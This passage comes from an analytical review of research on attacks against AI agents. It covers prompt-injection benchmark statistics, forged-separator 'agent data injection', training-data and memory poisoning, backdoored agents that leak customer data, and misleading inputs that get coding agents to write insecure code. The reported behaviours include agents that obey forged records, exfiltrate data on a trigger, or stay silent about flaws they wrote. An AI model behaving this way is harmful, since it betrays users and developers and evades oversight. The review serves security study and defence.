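- after 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The prediction for ten attempts is close, but the one for a hundred is far too high, probably because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ. For example, the model might never fail in 37% of scenarios, however often the attacker tries, and have a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt in the other 63%. The average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%, but the expected figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, so this one is only an illustration, but the success rate must vary between scenarios in some such way. The Opus 4.6 results show the same thing. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

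The average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to the company with the email assistant. A thousand messages will do no harm if its set-up is one of those that never fail, but otherwise the chance that at least one message gets through is 54% after ten messages and 90% after thirty. The company usually can't tell which kind of set-up it has without testing its own system.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success at 0.21% per attempt, Astra's rate in OpenAI's internal test. Real attackers don't get unlimited attempts, because hundreds of strange messages to one inbox may well attract attention. But if they can get access to the same model, they can practise elsewhere and send only the message that worked.

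### Why published rates run from zero to 100%

Much of the range in attack success rates comes from the number of attempts, and much of the rest from the setting. VentureBeat gives rates for Opus 4.6 of 0% in a coding environment and 78.6% in a graphical one. Rates within another benchmark, LivePI, vary by a comparable amount. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists overall rates from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate Wizwand leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, covers only injections that arrived through a group chat and lists a rate of 100% for all five models.

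That 100% comes from 15 cases, and a true rate of 82% would still produce 15 successes out of 15 about one time in twenty. A result of zero is uncertain too. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Those scenarios can't represent attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but even if they were a fair sample of everything a browser agent might meet, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

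The choice of attacks can raise or lower the measured success rate. A benchmark built from attacks that have already worked will produce high rates at first and low ones once developers have trained their models to resist those attacks. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%, so they plan to run new competitions regularly. Grading errors also affect the rates. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected such errors in the benchmark from the 2025 competition, so results from before and after the correction differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

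Despite these limits, tests run under fixed conditions are a good way to find out whether a new model resists injection better than an old one, or whether a safeguard helps. For example, safeguards for Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting cut the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, though the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

The rates don't measure how often real users are hit, because every attempt in a benchmark contains an attack and most emails and web pages don't. If, hypothetically, one page in 10,000 contained an injection and 1% of injections worked, an agent would be co-opted about once in a million page visits. A benchmark could only help estimate the 1% success rate, not how many pages contain injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly warns that OpenAI's figures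 are not the probability of a breach in real use.

Attackers in these tests also have unusual advantages. In the 2026 competition, they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking a stranger's agent would have to guess or discover much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. That seems slightly too strong, because better attackers, or the same ones with more time, might have succeeded more often.

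### Forged structure instead of instructions

Most of these tests measure how well an agent resists planted instructions, but *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that needs none. The attack, called agent data injection, exploits the mix of more and less trustworthy data that an agent reads. When an agent opens an email, for example, the mail system supplies the sender's address, which is fairly trustworthy, while the sender writes the body and can put anything in it. Punctuation and labels separate the two. The attacker writes body text that imitates these separators, so that part of it looks to the model like a second email from someone the user trusts.

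Choi and colleagues define the difference from ordinary injection with a comparison. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. An ordinary injection works when

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In words, the model behaves as if the attacker's text had been among its instructions. Agent data injection works when

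model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Here the model treats the attacker's text as part of the trusted data. The agent still does the job its user gave it, but it relies on a forged record.

Older attacks such as SQL injection also forge separators, and programmers stop many of them by altering special characters in outside text so that the receiving program doesn't treat them as separators. This works because an ordinary program follows exact rules, but a language model goes by resemblance and often treated the altered characters as real separators. Across six models, the forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON, a common format for labelled data, and 33% to 100% of the time in the simplified versions of web pages that browser agents read.

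The researchers then tried the attack on real products:

1. On a shopping site, a customer review imitated the page's list of buttons. The agent tried to open more reviews and pressed the button to buy the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser.
2. In a public discussion of a software bug, the user told the agent to apply only a fix from the project's maintainer. An outsider's comment contained what looked like a second comment, by the maintainer, and the agent ran the outsider's command.
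3. The description of a proposed change to some code contained a false record of the agent having already inspected it. The agent approved code that it had never read.

The second and third attacks worked on the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked the user for permission first, but this gave little protection because they explained the request with the false belief the attacker had given them. A user would read that the maintainer had recommended the command and would probably agree. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not say which button.

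Choi and colleagues also added their attack, agent data injection, to AgentDojo and ran it against agents with published defences. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while agent data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. An agent that resists nearly all the injections in the usual benchmarks can therefore still have a serious weakness that those benchmarks don't cover.

Although Choi and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, it has a lot in common with planting false facts. But a forged record is easier to expose than a false news report, since the website's software records who wrote each comment and the browser can identify each button. The model makes the mistake because it receives this information only as text, which an attacker can imitate. The agents vulnerable to the button attack numbered the items on a page in order. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas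 browser resisted it because it gave each item a random label, so the attacker couldn't predict which label to forge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

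## Experiments with poisoned training data, documents and memory

An instruction planted on a web page normally stops affecting an agent when the conversation ends. To affect later conversations, an attacker has to get text into the model's training data, the documents the agent searches, or the notes it saves for later.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers use a much smaller set of examples to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. If enough examples pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with some behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger, and in an agent the behaviour can be a tool call.

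*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to think an attacker had to control a certain percentage. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean writing 260 million poisoned tokens, which sounds impractical.

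They pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of computing power. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

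To test the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

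- for the 600-million-parameter model: 420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000
- for the 13-billion-parameter model: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%, or one token in 620,000

The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 poisoned documents still worked. If this holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to put the same number of documents.

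However, the experiment provides little evidence about agents. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any fine-tuning, but making a model write gibberish doesn't give an attacker control of an agent. They found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, though more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a product.

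The rule may not apply to every kind of poison either. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The post concludes that the percentage of poisoned examples matters for this attack. That comparison alone doesn't prove it, since 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough for the full effect.

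### Whether later training removes the poison

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how much of the effect of poisoned pretraining data remains after fine-tuning. They added short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse, to the pretraining data of small models. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and checked which company each model preferred. Before fine-tuning, the poison had a similar effect on models of every size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

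That result seems encouraging for large models, although even the largest one tested was tiny by current standards. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were significantly more susceptible to poison in their fine-tuning data. The two findings are compatible if larger models learn more from each example, because clean fine-tuning would then overwrite old poison faster and poisoned fine-tuning would do more damage. If so, an attacker who can tamper with the last stage of training has a large advantage over one who can only post poisoned text on the web.

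### Backdoors that make agents act

Developers teach a model to use tools in the last stage of training, often by fine-tuning it on traces, which are records of what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned this process. In a poisoned trace, a harmless-looking passage appears in a web page or a customer's record, and the agent's next action sends private information to an outside address. A model trained on enough of these traces also sends out private information when it encounters that passage in real use, and can then continue the user's task.

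The researchers gave the attacker three ways in:

- **Poisoned traces.** The attacker poses as a data supplier and sells or gives the developer traces that contain the backdoor.
- **Poisoned environment.** The developer has a stronger model generate traces by browsing websites or using tools. The attacker plants prompt injections there, the stronger model obeys them, and its mistakes become training examples for the new agent.
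- **Poisoned model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.

The experiments tested small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on simulated customer service and simulated websites. The attack success rate was the share of tasks in which the agent took the harmful action when the trigger was present.

| Way in | Test | Poisoned share of traces | Attack success rate |
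|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | Customer service | 5% | 99.7% |
| Poisoned traces | Websites | 5% | 99.0% |
| Poisoned environment | Customer service | 5% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | Websites | 2.3% | 91.7% |
| Poisoned model | Customer service | 50%, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% |
| Poisoned model | Websites | 50%, then clean fine-tuning | Near 100% |

Poisoning as few as 2% of traces could make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. With 5% of traces poisoned, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked customer data in 47% of cases, less than half the rate of the 7-billion-parameter model in the table. In the detailed results for poisoned traces, the agents never took the harmful action without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

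Boisvert and colleagues stress that the poisoned agents did their jobs better than the original models, which could reassure a developer. The improvement came from fine-tuning rather than the poison. In customer service, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after clean fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. A developer with a clean version might have noticed the gap, but one who unknowingly bought poisoned traces would have no clean version to compare. On the simulated websites, the clean and poisoned versions performed almost equally well.

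The usual checks worked poorly. The researchers screened the training traces with two guardrail models, which check text for attacks and harmful content. Both flagged poisoned and clean website traces at about the same rate, and neither caught any of the poisoned customer-service traces. Guardrails that monitored the finished agent also did little to stop the attack. Another method, which looked for unusual patterns inside the model, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless website tasks.

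Language models used as judges gave mixed results. On the websites, GPT-5 mini caught every harmful action with no false alarms. In customer service, it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since sending data to an address is only wrong if the user's task doesn't call for it. That probably explains part of the difference, but the judges' instructions also differed. For the websites, the researchers told the judge to look for attempts to smuggle data out. The customer-service instructions omitted this, even though the backdoor there leaked data. The judge might have done better if they had included it.

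A backdoored agent misbehaves only when it encounters the trigger, so an attacker who has poisoned the training data must still plant the trigger where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The planted text no longer needs to contain an instruction, however. One trigger in these experiments was a privacy notice, which a filter that looks for commands would not flag.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

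*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which mixing poison with clean data strengthened its effect, although one would expect mixing to weaken it or, at worst, make no difference.

Their main experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's habit by training on text that shows no sign of it, provided both started from the same model. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists answered everything in English. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones, written for other users by a copy that had no instruction about German. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question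 mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

Longer training doesn't explain this. The poisoned lists alone had no effect, even when training ran for as many steps as it did with the largest mixture. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could link German to either one. It probably links German mainly to the number task, which makes up most of each example, and ordinary conversation contains no number task to trigger the German. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name is left for the model to link to German.

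Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. Let *P* be the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones. Let *q* run from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match in everything but the trigger and the habit. The share of the habit that the model shows in conversation is then

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. Adding unrelated clean examples instead leaves the result at 3%, because *q* is zero. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is only a weak test of the formula, but the formula does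 get the general pattern right.

Another experiment trained a model on examples of a model gaming a grading script. Each example included a standing instruction to do so, a technique meant to keep the behavior from spreading to other situations. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that the developer would not want. Under that instruction, the rate was 6.7% after training only on the poisoned examples, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near its original level.

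These experiments all used small models, and none involved agents taking actions. In the German experiment, the effect also required a trigger that was missing from the clean data, at least about 500 poisoned examples, and clean data that resembled the poison. When the clean data was general instruction data, the model produced no German. But a developer who fine-tunes an agent normally has plenty of clean data that resembles the poison. Someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could see no effect, approve it, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with the rest of the training data.

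Reading the data isn't a complete safeguard either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Poisoned document collections

An attacker can also poison the documents an agent looks up, without changing the model. Many agents search a collection of documents, such as a company handbook, before they act. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's query, and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Those passages go into the agent's context. If an attacker has put false bank details for a supplier in the handbook, an agent with an invoice to pay may retrieve them and send the money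 to the attacker.

The search program must therefore rank the poisoned passage above the legitimate ones, and the model must base its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that both were achievable. With five poisoned passages for each targeted question, in collections of millions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because a poisoned passage competes only with other passages on its subject. Here too, the number of poisoned texts is more informative than their share of the collection.

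That experiment measured wrong answers, not actions, and the attacker had to know the question in advance. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning on three agents, which were built for driving decisions, question answering and work with health records. The researchers poisoned less than 0.1% of the collection or memory each agent consulted. When a request contained the attacker's trigger, the search returned the poisoned entries, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Requests without the trigger worked almost as well as before.

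Both experiments used models that are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The underlying problem has changed less, because a false bank account in a handbook contains no instruction for a better-trained model to refuse, and an agent with no other record of the account can't tell that it is false. Poisoned documents are easier to clean up than poisoned training data because nobody has to retrain a model.

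### Poisoned memory

An agent's memory is a collection of documents that the agent writes itself. After a task, it may save a note about the user's preferences or a record of the steps that worked. When a similar task comes up, it searches these notes and follows them. A false note can therefore change what the agent does weeks after the conversation that produced the note.

With *AgentPoison*, the attacker needed to write directly into the memory or collection. With MINJA, short for "memory injection attack" (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker needed only to be another user of the same agent. The attacker asked ordinary-looking questions that led the agent to save misleading records of its own reasoning. When a different user later asked something similar, the agent retrieved those records and copied the faulty reasoning.

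This depends on users sharing one memory. Giving each user a separate memory would stop it, but the agent then couldn't learn from one customer how to help the next. Separate memories wouldn't stop the attack that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, in which the user's own assistant read the attacker's text and saved part of it. In a team of agents, one agent's bad note can also influence the others, which is why *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists memory poisoning as one of nine categories of risk for such teams. Its list of possible threats was drafted with the help of AI and doesn't show how often memory poisoning would work.

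An agent's memory may also be harder to clean than a handbook. A handbook has an editor and older copies to compare it with, while an agent's notes pile up without anyone reading them. By the time someone finds a false note, it may have shaped later ones.

### Whether an attacker could get the poison in

Most of these experiments are open to the objection that the researchers inserted the poisoned data themselves. Souly and colleagues knew that all 250 documents would reach the model, but a real attacker would have to get them through web crawling, filtering and any other steps between a web page and a training set.

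Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten datasets, each a list of web addresses for images with a caption or a person's name for each image. Developers downloaded the images themselves, sometimes from lists that were years old. By then, some of the domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, which is at least 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of any one of the ten, depending on the dataset.

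Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. Six of the datasets later added integrity checks, which reveal whether a downloaded file differs from the original. The study also found a weakness in text datasets built from Wikipedia. The encyclopedia's periodic snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time a bad edit to be captured before volunteers removed it. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, however. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection.

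Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, so Graf and colleagues asked how often a comment posted on a random page would end up in training data. They multiplied three estimates:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text from the page
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove junk

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting.

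I would treat that figure with caution.

The 250-document threshold comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents each contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. When Graf and colleagues tested how such texts affect models, the smallest amount they gave their largest model was equivalent to roughly 10,000 comments. At a 0.13% survival rate, reaching that number would take nearly eight million attempts. An attacker could save a lot of effort by skipping pages without a comment section, but would also face logins and moderators. The study didn't fully test these obstacles because it simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites.

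The effect of poisoning also depends on the type of poison. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues measured might therefore never reach a model trained on rewritten text, while propaganda often would.

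Quality filters do little to stop poisoned text that reads well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text from Poison Fountain, a real campaign to get corrupted material into AI training data. A widely used quality filter rated 42.6% of it as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Poisoned texts from three published attacks also survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Passing a filter doesn't prove that the text changes a model, but Poison Fountain shows that people are trying to poison training data.

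Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write it, and note that few people have studied how practical this is. In the poisoned environment attack in *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker can work without an insider by planting injections in websites or tools that the developer's stronger model happens to use. But that model has to follow the injections often enough to poison a few percent of the traces, and newer models resist known injections much better than older ones did. Access to document collections varies most. A handbook that only staff can edit is fairly safe from outsiders, but almost anyone can add to a collection that takes in customer emails or public web pages.

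None of these studies traces poisoned data from a public web page, through pretraining and fine-tuning, to a harmful action by a finished agent. The path is much shorter for document collections and shared memories, where an attacker mainly needs write access.

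## Experiments that led programming agents to write insecure code

A programming agent reads bug reports, documentation and other people's code, and then writes code. An attacker who controls some of what it reads can try to make it run a command on the developer's computer, or write code that works but contains a security flaw. In the second case, the harm falls later on people who use the software.

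An attacker's command does its damage at once and would appear in a log of the agent's commands. A planted flaw is slower and less certain to cause harm, because the developer has to accept and release the code, and the attacker then has to find the flaw in the finished software and exploit it. But the flaw is harder to notice and can affect everyone who installs the program.

In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), researchers put a poisoned rule file, a set of project instructions that the agent reads as guidance, into five real codebases. They gave the programming assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary tasks and recorded the commands they ran. The success rate was as high as 84%, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). That rate is for running commands and doesn't measure how often an attacker can get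 the assistants to write flawed code.

### Three routes to a flaw

An attacker can poison the code a model learns from, mislead the agent through a project's files or documentation, or get it to use a malicious package (ready-made code from a public library).

Researchers studied poisoned training code first. Before there were programming agents, developers used autocompletion, in which a model suggests the next few words of code. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) added a few specially written files to the training data of two such systems, one based on GPT-2. The systems then suggested insecure code in situations the attacker had chosen. The attacker could also target a single developer or project, while everybody else mostly got normal suggestions. Existing defences were largely ineffective.

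Most of the newer experiments leave the model alone and change what the agent reads while it works.

### Flaws that would have been there anyway

Agents write insecure code even without an attacker. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined bug fixes by four agents and found flaws in the work of all four, such as command injection, which lets an outsider run commands on the computer running the program. *PRECEPT* (2026), which is about agents learning from their own security failures, assumes no attacker and treats every flaw as the agent's error.

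An experiment therefore has to compare poisoned runs with clean ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs in clean projects, and 200 of them have a flaw. It then does the same 1,000 tasks in projects that an attacker has tampered with, and 320 have a flaw. The attacker's effect is

320/1,000 − 200/1,000 = 12 percentage points

A study that reported only the 32% would blame the attacker for about 200 flaws that the agent would have written anyway.

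The number of tasks also matters, because an agent can write secure code on one try and insecure code on the next. With 1,000 programs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 8 to 16 percentage points. With 100 in each group and the same percentages, it is about 0 to 24 points, so the whole effect could be due to chance.

How often an agent writes insecure code without an attack matters less when the attacker wants a particular flaw at a chosen location, since the agent would rarely produce that by accident.

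### Misleading bug reports

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by someone who can only submit a bug report in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*. They rewrote the reports for real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 repair tasks. Each rewritten report still described the real bug but added false technical details that made a piece of flawed code look like part of the repair. Only an unusual input would reach that code, so the project's tests never ran it.

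The experiment covered 12 combinations of agent and model, using Claude and Gemini models that are now old. A patch (the agent's proposed change) counted as flawed if the scanner Bandit flagged the code and the rest of the program used it. Bandit searches Python code for dangerous patterns without running it. Of the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, 71% to 91% were flawed. For three competing attacks, the figure was at most 20%.

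Those percentages cover only patches that passed the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the simplest of the three agents, 48% of patches were correct and 78% of those had a security flaw, so about 37% of the bug reports led to a working but insecure patch. The researchers also tried to exploit the flaws and succeeded with 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination. They tried only a limited set of inputs, so the true share could be higher.

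The main results don't include a flaw rate for the original, benign bug reports, but it was probably close to zero for this particular flaw, given how poorly the competing attacks did.

A filter for harmful content detected the attack no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was right 60% to 71% of the time on an even mix of honest and malicious cases. But a project that ran Bandit on every patch would have received a warning for every flaw the study counted, because the study only counted flaws that Bandit flagged. The results show that the attack works against a project that accepts any patch that passes its tests, but they don't show that the attack is undetectable.

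### Misleading names

An attacker can also steer an agent without writing any false statements. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of variables and functions in public Python files. The new names suggested, for example, that some incoming data was already trustworthy. The files worked as before and contained no instructions or flaws. When an agent filled in a missing part of a file, the new names made it more likely to choose an insecure method.

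The researchers targeted four kinds of flaw: command injection; cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser; weak cryptography; and unsafe loading of saved data. They tested six agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the same small open model, Qwen 3.5 27B. The attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time on average.

The paper's 0% rate for the original files comes from how the researchers chose them. They kept a file only if the agent completed it ten times without producing the target flaw. A file with a 5% chance of a flaw on each try would pass that screen 60% of the time, so the true rate for the original files may well be above zero. Files that the researchers renamed in other ways are a better comparison. Random names produced the flaw 11.8% of the time and neutral names 6.6%, so malicious names added roughly 19 to 25 percentage points.

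The 31.1% figure may slightly overstate the attack's success rate, because it covers only files where the attack had already worked once. The researchers first tested each set of names on an agent and dropped any file where ten rounds of renaming had failed. A real attacker could select files the same way.

The attack's success rate varied a lot between models. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 5% to 12%, depending on the agent, while Gemma 4 31B reached 75% in one agent and about 12% in another. None of the models was among the strongest available. Telling the agent to avoid security flaws hardly helped. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, the average success rate fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but it rose in 15 of them.

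Seven scanners and AI reviewers found none of the target flaws in the renamed files because the flaws weren't there yet. In the finished code, Bandit or Semgrep, another scanner, caught every flaw in the study's count because the study counted only flaws that one of them flagged. A developer would do better to scan the agent's finished code than the files it reads.

### Project instructions and saved preferences

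In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested plain instructions rather than hints in variable names. They put the instructions in the project files that agents load at the start of every session. The malicious versions of these files presented safety checks as bad engineering, in either mild or forceful terms. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then did 36 tasks in real C and C++ projects, with and without the malicious files.

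The malicious files had almost no measurable effect. Changes in the share of secure code ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six were improvements. The two runs differed in security in 30 of 204 pairs. The clean run was the secure one in 15 of those pairs, and the run with the malicious file was in the other 15.

The pattern in the first 15 pairs, where the agent seemed to write secure code until it received an attacker's file, looks like ordinary variation once the other 15 are included. The study was small, though, and by a rough calculation from those pairs, it could have missed an average effect of about five points in either direction.

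The agents' own comments were a poor guide to whether the code was safe. In 18 sessions, an agent's reasoning described the file as an attack. In three of those sessions, the code was insecure although the clean run had produced secure code, and in two the reverse was true. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. The other two models made nearly all their remarks about the file only in their reasoning, which a developer might never read.

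Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, found a much larger effect in chat assistants that remember things between conversations. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to save a preference for an insecure method, giving easier debugging as the reason, and later asked for code in a new session. One of these methods was ECB, a weak way of encrypting data that leaves patterns visible. Vulnerable code was 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points more common with the saved preference than without it, depending on the model and programming language. Warnings to the user increased by less than the flaws did.

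Saved preferences worked when project files didn't because they came from the user, whom an assistant is supposed to obey, and each one named the exact insecure method for the task, while the project files gave only general advice. The ChatGPT and Gemini tests also date from mid-2025, so older models may explain part of the difference. The study involved no attacker. Someone who planted such a preference might get the same result, but that would need its own test.

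### Flaws that agents copy

Agents imitate the code around them, so an attacker may not need to persuade the agent of anything. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using some of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked the agent to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included a safety check and one where it didn't.

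With GPT-5.6 Sol, 91% of the new code was secure when the similar code was secure, and 42% when it wasn't. The gap averaged 35.4 points across the five models. When the researchers told the agents to follow the project's style, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew to 55 points. A general reminder about security narrowed the gap for every model but didn't close it.

This gap compares good examples with bad ones, so it overstates the harm the bad ones do. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications either alone, as a neutral baseline, or next to finished applications that they didn't need to read. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect is probably larger in the first experiment because the agent had to study the surrounding code to do its task.

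Three of the models identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases when the researchers asked them to review the code they had just written. But they seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Requesting a separate review is therefore an easy way to catch many, but not all, of these mistakes.

No attacker took part in these experiments. Sun and colleagues exclude deliberately planted flaws from their study but point out that planting them would exploit the same mechanism. An attacker who got one flawed function accepted into a project could have agents copy it into new code for as long as it stayed there, but would have little control over where the copies ended up.

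### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker uploads malicious code under the invented name to a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The malicious package may run on the developer's machine during installation and may also end up in the finished product.

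The best-known measurements, by Spracklen and colleagues, come from 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, did no worse than the others, but the best of the five only matched the best model of 2024.

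Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher. They counted some real packages as invented when the package names differed from the names used in code. For example, a program that uses "cv2" needs a package called "opencv-python". The November 2026 version corrects this and checks every name against the live libraries.

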